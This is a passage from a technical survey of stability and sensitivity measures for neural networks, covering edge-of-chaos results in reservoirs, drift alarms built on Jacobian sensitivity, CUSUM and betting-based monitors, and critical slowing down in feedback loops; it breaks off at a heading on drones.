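The first sum covers the attention weight matrices W, with σ(W) the spectral norm of each, and the second covers the bias vectors b. A matrix with spectral norm 1.1 adds 0.04 to the penalty, and one with spectral norm 2 adds 9. The penalty raised Sudoku accuracy in their model, and raised it more in a related design built from artificial oscillators. They chose the penalty's strength by accuracy on the harder puzzles, so the gain on those puzzles is probably overstated. The penalty controls each weight matrix separately rather than the Jacobian of the whole update, so the improvement doesn't show that an exponent of zero is best.

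### Networks that do better away from the edge

Reservoir computers, the family that includes echo state networks, do not always perform best at the edge of chaos. In *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers*, Carroll (2019) varied two settings at a time in reservoirs with several kinds of units, and found that performance was sometimes best at the edge and sometimes poor there.

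In *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, Carroll (2020) built reservoirs of 100 units that received one variable of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, and had to reproduce another. The error was lowest just before the reservoir became unstable with one choice of settings, but rose as the reservoir approached instability with another.

The second case arose because the reservoir's exponents overlapped with those of its input. The Lorenz system has exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.6 per unit of time, which give it a Lyapunov dimension of 2.06. If the reservoir's slowest disturbances fade at a rate of 20, adding its exponents to the list doesn't change this dimension. If they fade at a rate of 1, the formula from the section on recurrent networks gives 2 + 0.9/1 = 2.9. The reservoir's activity then has a more complicated shape than the signal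 it should represent, and the readout recovers the missing coordinate less accurately.

This problem did not arise in a third reservoir, which had a different input, but the error still wasn't lowest at the edge of chaos. Carroll attributes this to a mismatch between the reservoir's signals and the signal it had to produce. The examples came from a search over random settings, so they show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. A 2026 review, *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, accepts that the edge-of-chaos rule is not universal.

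The same experiments give a practical reason to set the upper limit below zero. Some reservoirs diverged to infinity while their long-run exponent was still negative. Their exponent over a single step had turned positive in part of the state space, and one large burst there was enough to make them diverge.

### The whole spectrum as a predictor

The largest exponent is a good general guide only if it separates accurate networks from inaccurate ones on any task. Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman (2022), in *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance*, tested this on three tasks with 1,200 to 1,600 trained networks each. They split the networks at the median of a statistic, treated one half as predicted to be accurate, and compared the predictions with the networks' actual accuracy. The F1 score in the table combines the share of accurate networks that were predicted to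 be accurate with the share of those predictions that were correct. Random guessing gives about 0.5 when half of the networks count as accurate.

| Task | Largest exponent | Mean exponent | Learned summary of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a sum of four sine waves | 0.504 | 0.705 | 0.724 |
| Predict the next character in a novel | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Recognise digits read row by row | 0.566 | 0.609 | 0.859 |

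The learned summary comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each spectrum to a few numbers. This one was also trained to predict accuracy. The largest exponent was a good guide for text but almost useless for sine waves.

However, a split at the median can miss a best value in the middle of the range. Suppose exponents are spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 and the accurate networks are exactly those within 0.05 of zero. Splitting at zero gives an F1 score of only 0.5, although an upper and a lower limit together would identify every accurate network. The low scores therefore rule out "lower is better" and "higher is better", but not a healthy band.

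On the digit task, a version of the summary also predicted final accuracy before training began, with an F1 score of 0.85. After a tenth of the training, its score was 0.89, compared with 0.35 for a prediction from the current loss. Some of this success may come from recognising the type of network, because the test mixed eight designs and the plainest one never reached high accuracy. An operator with a single design would therefore probably get less accurate predictions, and would need many trained networks to build the summary.

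### Sensitivity against confidence

As a network approaches the edge of instability, it responds more strongly to its input, but its own fluctuations also become larger and slower. In *Finite integration time can shift optimal sensitivity away from criticality*, Azizpour, Priesemann and colleagues (2026) worked out how these effects combine. They simulated 10,000 randomly connected spiking units and varied the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, which is 1 at the critical point. Their readout averaged the activity of a fifth of the units over a time T to distinguish two input strengths.

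If both inputs are equally likely, the smallest possible error rate is

ε = ½ ∫ min{P(o | h₁), P(o | h₂)} do,

where P(o | h) is the probability of output o under input h. The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap.

In an invented example with bell-shaped distributions, a network far from the edge produces average outputs 0.1 apart for the two inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the error rate is 5%. Nearer the edge, the network is twice as sensitive, with averages 0.2 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.1 and the error rate rises to 16%. If the readout averages for long enough to bring that standard deviation down to 0.04, the error rate falls to 0.6%. Longer averaging helps the network far from the edge much less, because most of its noise is added after the averaging, so the network nearer the edge now has the lower error rate.

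In the simulations, the number of inputs that the readout could distinguish with at most 10% error peaked at an eigenvalue below 1 for every finite T, and the peak moved towards 1 as T grew. With time steps of one millisecond, disturbances in the best networks decayed over roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, which corresponds to eigenvalues of about 0.90 to 0.99.

The healthy range therefore depends on how quickly the system must answer. An operator who shortens the averaging time for faster responses should set the range again, even though the network hasn't changed. The direction of the shift may not carry over to other networks. This model moves from silence to self-sustained activity at its critical point, whereas Azizpour and colleagues cite earlier work on networks with a transition to chaos, in which noise gave an advantage to those slightly on the chaotic side.

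### Widening the range with gain control

Instead of tuning a network to a narrow range, a designer can make the useful range wider. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and dynamical strategies to prevent runaway excitation in reservoir computing*, did this with automatic gain control in a reservoir of 50 tanh units. A controller keeps a running average Ā of the activity, measured as the root mean square over all units, and adjusts a factor g that multiplies every recurrent weight:

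g(t) = g(t−1) · exp(−0.25 (Ā(t) − 0.25)).

If the average activity is 0.65, the controller lowers g by about 10% per step. If activity drops below 0.25, g rises.

The reservoirs had to produce a different output sequence for each of two short input patterns. Without the controller, strongly coupled reservoirs performed at chance level for most mixtures of positive and negative weights, and accuracy rose only in two narrow bands at the borders of chaos. With the controller, accuracy was high for every mixture. The controller is designed to produce moderate activity rather than an exponent of zero, and it removed the chaotic regime altogether. This result comes from one small artificial task.

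The study also shows that ranges set on network-wide averages can fail to distinguish accurate networks from inaccurate ones. With very unbalanced weights, weakly and strongly coupled reservoirs had nearly the same fluctuations, correlations and saturation, but the weakly coupled ones were almost perfectly accurate and the strongly coupled ones performed at chance. They differed in a tiny response to the input on top of the large common activity, and averages over all units did not show this difference.

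Gain control can also hide a problem. If the weights or inputs change, the controller may hold activity at 0.25 while the gain g moves far from its usual value, so g needs its own healthy range. The state used to compute a Lyapunov exponent should also include g and Ā, because a disturbance can travel through them.

### Correlation and cause

Training changes thousands of weights at once, so it can raise accuracy and move the exponent towards zero without either causing the other. Normalization, weight decay and the number of attention heads can also affect both. The case for a causal effect is stronger in reservoirs, where the researcher sets the recurrent weights by hand, but scaling those weights also changes saturation and memory.

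An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train a network from each of, say, 20 random initializations five times, using a penalty to pull the largest exponent towards a different target each time (−0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2). They would confirm that the exponents reached their targets and compare test accuracy at equal training loss. They would then repeat the experiment using another way to move the exponent, such as a fixed gain on the recurrent weights.

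If accuracy peaked at the same exponent under both methods, the exponent itself would probably matter, whereas different peaks would mean that the exponent is a by-product of whatever each method changes. Another group of networks could train with the exponent held at its starting value. If they became just as accurate, the exponent's usual movement towards zero would not be necessary for that accuracy. None of the studies above ran this comparison.

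An operator can use a reading to detect that a network has changed without knowing whether the reading causes good performance or merely accompanies it, as long as the operator doesn't try to repair the network by forcing the reading back.

### Setting a range

Since no universal target exists, the range has to come from the network itself:

1. Choose a model that passes its task tests. Fix the measurement, including the size of the disturbance, the number of steps and the number format.
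2. Collect inputs that represent real use and sort them by type. For a language model, the types might be short questions, long documents and program code.
3. Measure each input and record percentiles for each type.
4. Damage copies of the model in known ways, and record their readings and error rates.
5. Set a lower and an upper limit for each type, then check on fresh inputs how often the healthy model falls outside them.

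The following numbers are invented. A recurrent network recognises spoken commands, and its operator measures the largest exponent over 100 steps on 1,000 recordings of each type.

| Input type | 1st percentile | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud speech | −0.110 | −0.075 | −0.045 |
| Quiet speech | −0.060 | −0.035 | −0.012 |
| Silence | −0.030 | −0.015 | −0.004 |

A single range for all recordings would run from roughly −0.11 to −0.01, so a reading of −0.02 on loud speech would pass even though it is far above the usual values for loud speech. Estimating the outer percentiles takes many recordings, because only one in 100 lies above the 99th percentile.

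The operator then damages copies of the network and measures them on loud speech. The input response is the typical change in the output scores per unit change in the input. In the healthy network, its 1st and 99th percentiles are 2.4 and 3.6.

| Network | Median exponent | Median input response | Wrong commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −0.075 | 3.0 | 4% |
| Recurrent weights × 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.1 | 11% |
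| Recurrent weights × 0.9 | −0.15 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Recurrent weights × 1.1 | −0.02 | 3.7 | 6% |
| Recurrent weights × 1.2 | +0.03 | 5.5 | 19% |
| Input weights halved | −0.065 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Output labels exchanged | −0.075 | 3.0 | 99% |

The operator keeps the 99th percentile of the healthy readings, −0.045, as the upper limit on the exponent. This limit flags more than half of the recordings from the network with weights scaled by 1.1, which still makes few errors but is close to a network that fails badly. The lower limit can be looser. A limit of −0.110 would flag most recordings from the network scaled by 0.9, which loses only one percentage point of accuracy. A limit of −0.18 lets most of those recordings pass and still flags the typical recording from the network scaled by 0.8.

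Halving the input weights leaves the exponent well inside its range, so the operator also needs limits on the input response, here 2.4 and 3.6. Both checks miss the fault in the last network, where exchanging the output labels makes nearly every answer wrong without changing any exponent or singular value. Only recordings with known correct answers can reveal that kind of damage, so the operator should keep a small set of them and regularly test the network on it.

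These limits apply only to one trained network. The comparison of training methods by Engelken and colleagues suggests that a retrained copy with the same accuracy may have different exponents. The operator can measure each new version, or base the limits on several copies trained from different random starts. The number of readings outside the limits that should trigger an alarm depends on how often the operator measures and on the consequences of a false alarm.

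## Using sensitivity readings to warn of drift

Covariate drift is a change over time in the inputs a deployed network receives, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. For example, a camera lens collects dust, or a hospital begins to admit older patients. Operators often learn the correct answers (the labels) late or never, so they want an alarm that uses only the inputs and the network. The obvious choice is to measure how far recent inputs have moved from the training data.

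The size of that shift alone is a poor warning sign, because a network responds strongly to some input changes and barely to others. In the digit classifier from the second section, for example, the worst small change moves the scores 26 times as far as a typical change of the same length. Inputs can also move further from the decision boundary on the correct side, which does no harm. In *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) attribute the many false alarms of input-only tests to harmless shifts of this kind.

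Large samples make the problem worse. If one input feature shifts by a hundredth of its standard deviation, a comparison of two sets of 10,000 inputs will usually miss the shift, but with a million inputs in each set the difference is seven standard errors. Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025) warn in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* that with enough data even trivial differences become statistically significant.

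### From moving inputs to changing risk

Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, bounds how much the risk of a network with fixed weights can vary by combining the speed of the drift with the network's sensitivity in the direction of the drift. The risk r(t) is the expected loss at time t, where the loss measures how wrong an answer is. The variance of r(t) over a deployment of length T is the average squared difference between r(t) and its mean over that time.

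The derivation has three steps. The first uses a standard inequality, which holds because a quantity that changes slowly cannot get far from its mean:

Var(r) ≤ (T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ r′(t)² dt.

The second step expresses r′(t) in terms of the inputs. Let X be the input at time t, Ẋ its velocity and g(x) the expected loss at input x. By the chain rule, r′(t) is the average of ∇g(X)·Ẋ over all inputs.

The third step assumes that the drift changes the loss at most β times as fast as it changes the network's output:

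|∇g(X)·Ẋ| ≤ β ‖J Ẋ‖.

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so r′(t)² is at most β² times the average of ‖J Ẋ‖². Putting this into the first inequality gives Landers's bound,

Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J Ẋ‖² dt,

where E denotes the average over inputs. The bound is small if the inputs move slowly or if the network is flat in the direction in which they move.

The bound requires three assumptions. First, inputs must move along continuous paths with a finite average squared speed, which excludes sudden jumps such as those caused by replacing a sensor. Second, the chain rule must hold along those paths, as it does for ReLU networks if the paths spend no time at the points where a unit switches on or off. Third, the limit β must hold, which it does if the loss depends on the input only through the network's output and its slope with respect to that output is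 at most β. For the usual loss on a yes-or-no question with a fixed target, β is 1.

Suppose two models receive the same inputs, which drift by 0.1 a day for 10 days. One has a constant sensitivity of 0.2 along the drift and the other a sensitivity of 5, and β is 1 for both.

| | Flat model | Steep model |
|---|---|---|
| Total input shift | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity along the drift | 0.2 | 5 |
| Output change per day | 0.02 | 0.5 |
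| Output change per day, squared | 0.0004 | 0.25 |
| Bound on the standard deviation of risk | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation if the risk rises steadily at the fastest allowed rate | 0.058 | 1.44 |

The bound for the steep model is √(10 · 10 · 0.25/π²) = 1.6. An alarm based only on the input shift would treat the two models the same, although their possible variation in risk differs 25-fold. The last row shows that the bound is nearly exact in the worst case. In most deployments the loss will change more slowly than β allows, so the bound will be looser. In Landers's main simulation, the bound held but was well above the measured variance.

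### A score for each block of inputs

For monitoring, Landers divides the input stream into blocks and computes a score for each,

h = s² G.

The speed s is the distance between the mean inputs of two successive blocks, divided by the time between them. G is the average of ‖J v‖² over the inputs in the block, where v is the unit vector in the direction the mean moved. In the example above, h is the squared output change per day. Computing G takes one Jacobian-vector product per input, so a block of 100 inputs takes roughly as much computation as 200 forward passes.

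Unlike a plain Jacobian norm, the product h does not change when the units of an input change. If Δμ is the movement of the mean per unit of time, h is the average of ‖J Δμ‖², and a change of input units scales J and Δμ by factors that cancel. The product still depends on the units of the output.

The means of two blocks differ by chance even without drift, so an operator has to compare the score with healthy scores from blocks of the same size. With 128 standardised inputs that vary independently and 100 readings per block, the two means are typically √(2 · 128/100) = 1.6 apart. Block means can also hide drift. If half of the readings rise by one unit and the other half fall by one, the mean does not change and h is zero, even if the network now fails on both halves.

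### Training a network to ignore the drift

The bound also suggests a training penalty, which Landers calls drift-aligned tangent regularization. Training minimises the usual loss plus

λ₁ E‖J V‖_F² + λ₂ E‖J P‖_F².

The columns of V are the directions in which the designer expects the inputs to drift, and P projects onto all the other directions. The penalty flattens the network only along the expected drift when λ₂ = 0, and in every direction when the two penalty weights are equal.

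The main test used three years of recordings from 16 gas sensors, split into ten batches, with 128 input features. The network had to identify five gases. It trained on the first two batches, batches 3 to 5 were used to choose the settings, and batches 6 to 10 simulated deployment. Landers estimated four drift directions from the first five batches. The table shows results for the deployment batches, averaged over ten training runs.

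| Penalty | Loss | Variance of the loss between batches | Loss in the last batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.646 | 3.01 | 57.6% |
| Drift directions only | 1.24 | 0.340 | 1.95 | 68.0% |
| All directions equally | 1.27 | 0.021 | 1.14 | 50.3% |
| Strong along the drift, very weak elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.179 | 1.49 | 66.0% |
| Strong along the drift, moderate elsewhere | 0.97 | 0.043 | 1.09 | 60.0% |

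Giving every gas a probability of 20% would produce a loss of 1.61. The ordinary network's loss was higher even though it was right more than half the time, so it must have been very confident in many of its wrong answers.

Flattening the network along the drift raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Accuracy was lower when the penalty also covered other directions. Smoothing all directions equally gave by far the steadiest loss but reduced accuracy to seven points below the ordinary network's. The two mixed penalties fell in between. Accuracy also differed widely between gases, which the averages do not show. The network with the moderate extra penalty recognised 37.2% of acetaldehyde samples, compared with 7.3% for a less strongly smoothed one.

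The choice of directions mattered. Landers repeated the training with ten random sets of four directions, and the average loss was 2.12, almost the same as without a penalty. But to find the right directions, Landers needed known gas concentrations to separate the ageing of the sensors from changes in what they were exposed to. Many deployments have no such calibration data.

Two regression tasks gave weaker support. In one, a network predicted carbon monoxide levels in an Italian city from gas sensors and weather readings. The penalty lowered the mean squared error from 0.449 to 0.432 when the drift directions came from the deployment period itself. When they came from before the deployment, which is all a real operator would have, the error was 0.445, and the variance of the risk improved in only four of ten runs. Smoothing in all directions gave the lowest error, 0.415.

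The other network predicted power consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan from the weather and the calendar. Applying the penalty along directions from before the deployment lowered the error by 36%, but applying it along random directions lowered the error by 37%. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that the penalty helped because it was aligned with the drift.

### How well the score warned

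Landers tested the monitoring score on the two regression tasks, using networks already trained with the penalty, and compared each block's score with the squared change in risk from that block to the next. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if both quantities rank the blocks in the same order and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Signal | Air quality | Power consumption |
|---|---|---|
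| Squared drift speed, s² | 0.17 | −0.34 |
| Squared sensitivity, G | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| Score for one block, h | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Average score over two blocks | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average score over three blocks | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The score for a single block was nearly useless on the air-quality data. Averaging scores raised the correlation with the later change in risk to 0.35, which is still weak. If the average score and the change in risk are roughly jointly normal, the block with the higher average score in a random pair precedes the larger change about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

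On the power data, sensitivity alone did about as well as the averaged score. The correlations are very uncertain because the deployment had only six monthly blocks. The air-quality result is better evidence for combining the two factors, since neither did well there alone. A squared change counts improvement as well as deterioration, so a high score indicates that the risk may change but not in which direction. Landers presents the score as a diagnostic and does not claim it is an optimal detector.

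### When the network's slope is not the cause

A network can become less accurate under covariate drift even if its output does not change. For example, a forecaster that always gives a 10% chance of rain has an expected loss of 0.33 in a dry season, when it rains on 10% of days. If humidity rises and it rains on 60% of days, the loss climbs to 1.42. The relation between humidity and rain has stayed the same, so this is covariate drift, but the forecaster's Jacobian and its score h are both zero throughout.

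Landers handles such cases with a remainder term q, the speed at which the loss would change if the network's output stayed fixed. The bound then becomes

Var(r) ≤ (T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E(β‖J Ẋ‖ + q)² dt.

In a simulation, Landers made the probability of the correct label depend increasingly steeply on the input. Without any dependence, the penalty removed nearly all variation in risk. With the steepest dependence, the network's output was still almost constant along the drift, but the variance of its risk had risen from 0.00000006 to 0.0055. In all 400 penalised runs where the label probability varied with the input, the bound with q held and the bound without q failed. Calculating q requires knowing how the labels depend on the inputs, so an operator cannot get it from the network alone.

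Concept drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct answers, is even harder to detect. After a rise in interest rates, for example, the same kinds of loan applicants may default more often. If the applications look the same as before, any quantity computed from the inputs and the fixed weights, including gradients, activations and Lyapunov exponents, will have the same distribution. An alarm that uses no labels therefore can't detect pure concept drift, and the operator needs at least some recent correct answers.

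### Other signals

The score h is one of several candidates for a drift alarm.

| Signal | Needs correct answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity along the drift | No | Misses changes that leave the mean input in place |
| Distribution of hidden activations | No | Reacts to harmless shifts |
| Disagreement between sampled predictions | No | Noisy in small samples |
| Gradients of the loss in the last layer | Yes | Has to wait for outcomes |
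| Distances between representations of fixed prompts | No | Registers changes to the model, not to its inputs |

Ayers and colleagues tested the activations of three small digit classifiers. For each hidden unit, they sorted 500 activations from validation images and 500 from new images into 30 bins and compared the counts with a chi-squared test. They repeated this with other subsets and counted a unit as passing if it passed more than half of its tests. When they inverted the images, accuracy fell from about 90% to 5–11%, and fewer than 1% of units passed. As they added more noise to the images, accuracy and pass rates fell together.

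Only 60–77% of units passed even on ordinary test images, although each test had a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. Part of the cause may be that the chi-squared formula treats the expected counts as exact. Here they came from another sample of 500, and their sampling error roughly doubles the typical test statistic when nothing has changed. An operator using this method should compare new pass rates with the rate measured when the network is healthy, not with 99%.

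*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a different method, D3M, meant to react only to harmful shifts. It trains the network's last layer to output a probability distribution over scores, draws many sets of predictions from this distribution, and counts how often each set disagrees with the network's usual answers. The alarm goes off if the highest disagreement rate exceeds nearly all the rates measured on healthy data. In effect, D3M measures how sensitive the decisions are to small changes in the scores.

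With 50 inputs per check and a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts in images of tissue samples, 74% in small photographs and 69% in heart-disease records. The heart-disease rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs, so a single installation could do far better or worse. An earlier method, Detectron, detected 96%, 83% and 82% respectively, but it needs the original training data and retrains the network during monitoring.

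When outcomes arrive soon after each prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights can reveal drift that the average squared error does not. Suppose a network's errors are +1 or −1 at random, and after a change they are +1 whenever some hidden feature z is positive and −1 whenever it is negative. The average squared error is 1 in both cases. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient with respect to the weight on z is the error times z, so its average rises from zero to the average absolute value of z.

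Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, use this signal for networks that predict the behaviour of a physical system. They smooth the gradient g(t) with a running average,

z(t) = λ g(t) + (1 − λ) z(t−1),

and measure its distance from the healthy average ḡ,

T² = (z − ḡ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − ḡ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of healthy gradients. In their comparison, keeping only the diagonal of Σ gave the shortest delays and the fewest false alarms, because the full matrix is hard to estimate from limited data. They tested the method on a simulated dynamical system and on a simulation of metal 3D printing. Covariate drift can also set off this alarm if it takes the network into regions where it predicts badly.

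### Changes to the model itself

Sometimes the model changes while the inputs stay the same, because a supplier fine-tunes it or stores its weights with fewer digits. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes a check that uses a fixed set of prompts. Each version of the model turns the prompts into vectors, and the tester computes the cosine distance between every pair of vectors within each version. Fifty prompts give 1,225 distances per version. The drift is one minus the rank correlation between the old version's distances and the new version's.

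Raju applied this to 23 pairs of models. In 22 of them, the second model was the first with further training to follow instructions or hold conversations. The other pair was two versions of Pythia, one trained on data without duplicates. The average drift was 25.1%, compared with 12.9% when measured with CKA, a common similarity measure that gives most weight to the directions with the largest variation. For the Llama models, the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%.

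When Raju added increasing amounts of noise to 26 models, CKA, the new measure and a third called Procrustes all tracked the loss of accuracy equally well, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.94. The new measure crossed a 5% threshold before CKA in 19 models and at the same time in the other seven. This doesn't show that it is a better detector, because a measure that gives larger values will cross any shared threshold sooner, and its values may also fluctuate more when a model is healthy.

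In a comparison that doesn't depend on the threshold, all three measures separated harmful from harmless changes almost perfectly on models with small added weight changes. They scored between 0.987 and 0.990, where 1 is perfect. When Raju set each threshold to allow 5% false alarms, the new measure caught 90.2% of harmful changes and Procrustes caught 85.4%.

Raju also reports that Procrustes raised about six times as many false alarms. The paper gives the rates as 6.5% and 38.7% in one place and 7.3% and 44% in another. The choice of thresholds may explain most of that gap. For an operator, which measure to use probably matters less than calibrating the threshold on harmless updates, such as a change of number format that leaves accuracy unchanged.

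### A detector that depended on its random seed

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) shows how fragile a promising warning sign can be. Arunan treated the activations at five depths of an image classifier as signals, extracted their frequencies and other features, and trained a small second network to predict from these when the classifier would be wrong. Arunan measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer, which is 50% for guessing.

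The method averaged 79.0% over three training runs, far above the 50–56% of most methods based on the classifier's output. But the three runs, which differed only in their random seed, scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2% (a standard deviation of 25 points), so one of the three detectors was no better than chance. On a smaller classifier, the method scored 51.9%.

"Spectral drift", the signal the method is named after, was also weak. It measures the distance between the frequency patterns of successive layers, and it was only 1.9% higher for errors than for correct answers. With 10,000 images this difference was highly statistically significant, but ranking images by drift alone would place an error above a correct answer only about 54% of the time. Removing the frequency features from the detector raised its score from 90.9% to 95.8%, although Arunan cautions that the two versions trained for different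 lengths of time. Anyone who trains a detector should repeat the training with several seeds and report the worst result along with the average.

### Setting the alarm

Whichever signal the operator chooses, the procedure is similar:

1. Collect a reference window of healthy readings, as in the previous section, that covers nights and weekends. Calculate the mean and standard deviation from one part of it, and keep the rest for step 3.
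2. Combine new readings into a running statistic, so that small but lasting changes add up.
3. Choose a threshold that the statistic rarely crosses on the healthy readings kept from step 1.
4. After an alarm, obtain correct answers for a random sample of recent inputs and compare the error rate with the healthy one.

The alarm threshold must depend on the number of checks. An hourly check runs 720 times in 30 days, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per check will produce about seven false alarms. The chance of a month without any is less than one in a thousand. With ten signals, the expected number rises to 72. Panda and colleagues test every input feature separately, so they divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features.

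An operator who checks hourly and accepts one false alarm a month needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 720, or 0.14%. Chen and colleagues point out that estimating a threshold directly takes about as many healthy readings as there are checks per false alarm, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 10,000 readings. They instead fit a curve to the highest readings in a smaller set.

A running statistic achieves more with the same readings. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far the readings exceed their healthy mean,

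S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5),

where z(t) is the reading's distance above the mean in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum drift back to zero when nothing has changed. If readings are independent and follow a bell curve, the two kinds of alarm compare as follows.

| Alarm rule, checked hourly | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a lasting shift of one standard deviation |
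|---|---|---|
| One reading above the 99th percentile | 100 hours | 11 hours |
| CUSUM above 5 | About 940 hours | 10 hours |

With nearly the same delay, CUSUM raises about one ninth as many false alarms. For a sudden shift of four standard deviations, the single check is slightly faster. Neighbouring readings are often correlated in practice, which makes false alarms from a running sum more frequent, so the threshold should come from healthy readings in their original order. (A rise in that correlation can itself be a warning sign, as the next section explains.)

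Some newer methods guarantee the time between false alarms without assuming a bell curve. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat monitoring as a series of bets. Before each new item arrives, the program chooses a function f that should be higher if the data have changed. The gain r is the value of f on the new item minus its average over a set of healthy items, and the program updates

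M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) (1 + λ r(t)),

where λ is small enough to keep the second factor positive. Without a change, the expected gain is close to zero, and M grows on average by only about 1 per check. An alarm at M = 720 therefore comes, on average, after at least 720 healthy checks. If λr is 0.1 at every check after a change, M starts from zero and reaches 720 after 45 checks.

The advantage is that f may change at every step, so the program can learn what kind of shift is taking place. The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of healthy items approaches infinity, but 30 were enough in the experiments. These items must also stay separate from the data the program uses to choose f.

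The labelled sample in step 4 has to be large enough to show whether the error rate has risen. Suppose the healthy error rate is 4% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 8%. Among 50 labelled inputs, expected errors rise from 2 to 4, which could easily be chance. Among 300, they rise from 12 to 24, an increase of about three and a half standard errors.

Labelling inputs only after alarms could miss concept drift, which may never set off a label-free alarm. Labelling ten randomly chosen inputs a day would provide 300 labels a month, with or without an alarm. If labels arrive steadily, the operator can monitor the risk, or expected loss, directly. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) use the betting approach to do this in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026)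 likewise tests whether the expected loss has risen too far above its normal level, rather than whether the data have changed.

Retraining after a confirmed alarm can make a network worse if the new data are few or noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore retrain a copy while the old network stays in use. They then test both on a fresh batch of data and replace the old network only if the copy's loss is lower by a statistically significant amount. After the switch, the operator has to collect a new reference window.

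### Evidence from real deployments

Landers's sensor and power data came from the field, but the deployment was a replay of old recordings. Nguyen and colleagues also replayed old data, using hospital records. They trained a network on data from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. The patient data changed over time, but the network lost little or no accuracy, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. They also created an artificial age shift by training the network on adults aged 18 to 52 and adding more and more patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and the methods they compared it with all detected the change.

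Zhou and colleagues studied an AI program used at the University of California, San Francisco, to draft clinical notes for doctors to edit. They analysed the rheumatology department's drafts and edits from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known update of the program. Detectors that learned the direction of the shift detected it much sooner than those with a fixed direction. One of the faster detectors used a language model to describe the change in words. According to its description, doctors spent less effort after the update on restructuring notes and deleting irrelevant passages. Many of the rheumatologists confirmed that the update had improved the notes.

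## Detecting loss of stability when outputs feed back into inputs

When a network's outputs affect its later inputs, errors in the outputs can feed back and grow. A drone's autopilot adjusts the rotor speeds, which changes how the drone moves and therefore what the autopilot measures next. A weather simulator forecasts the next six hours, then uses that forecast to predict the following six. Tests on single recorded inputs miss this error growth because recorded inputs do not change in response to the network's outputs.

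Suppose a controller has to keep a quantity x at zero. It measures x and applies a correction of −1.2x, so that

x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2 x(t) = −0.2 x(t),

and a disturbance shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. If the measurement arrives one step late, the rule becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2 x(t−1). The eigenvalues of this loop have an absolute value of √1.2 = 1.095, so the disturbance oscillates and grows by almost 10% per step. If the measurement is on time but a new motor doubles the effect of every correction, the factor is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, and the loop is again unstable.

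The controller's own Jacobian is −1.2 in all three cases. Stability depends on both the network and its surroundings, so a tester has to examine the Jacobian of the whole loop, including its delays, motors and sensors. After wear or damage, an operator rarely has an accurate model of all these parts.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Critical slowing down is the slower recovery from disturbances that a system shows as it nears a loss of stability. It can reveal a weakening loop without a model. The simplest example is one variable with noise,

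x(t+1) = a x(t) + e(t),

where the disturbances e(t) are independent, with mean zero and variance s². This is the one-unit network from the first section, driven by noise. Its recovery slows as the step-to-step factor a approaches 1.

The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each value and the next. Multiplying the equation by x(t) and averaging shows that the covariance of x(t+1) and x(t) is a times the variance of x, because the new disturbance is unrelated to x(t). Dividing by the variance leaves a. For the variance V itself, squaring the equation and averaging gives V = a²V + s², so

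V = s² / (1 − a²).

| Factor a | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 |

The operator can compute both statistics from a recording of x, without access to the weights. There is no need to disturb the system deliberately, because everyday noise already disturbs it. The correlation between neighbouring readings, which was a problem for the drift alarms in the previous section, is used here to detect loss of stability.

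A short recording gives an imprecise estimate of the autocorrelation. With n readings, the typical error is about √((1 − a²)/n), or 0.04 for a = 0.9 and 100 readings.

### Drones with damaged propellers

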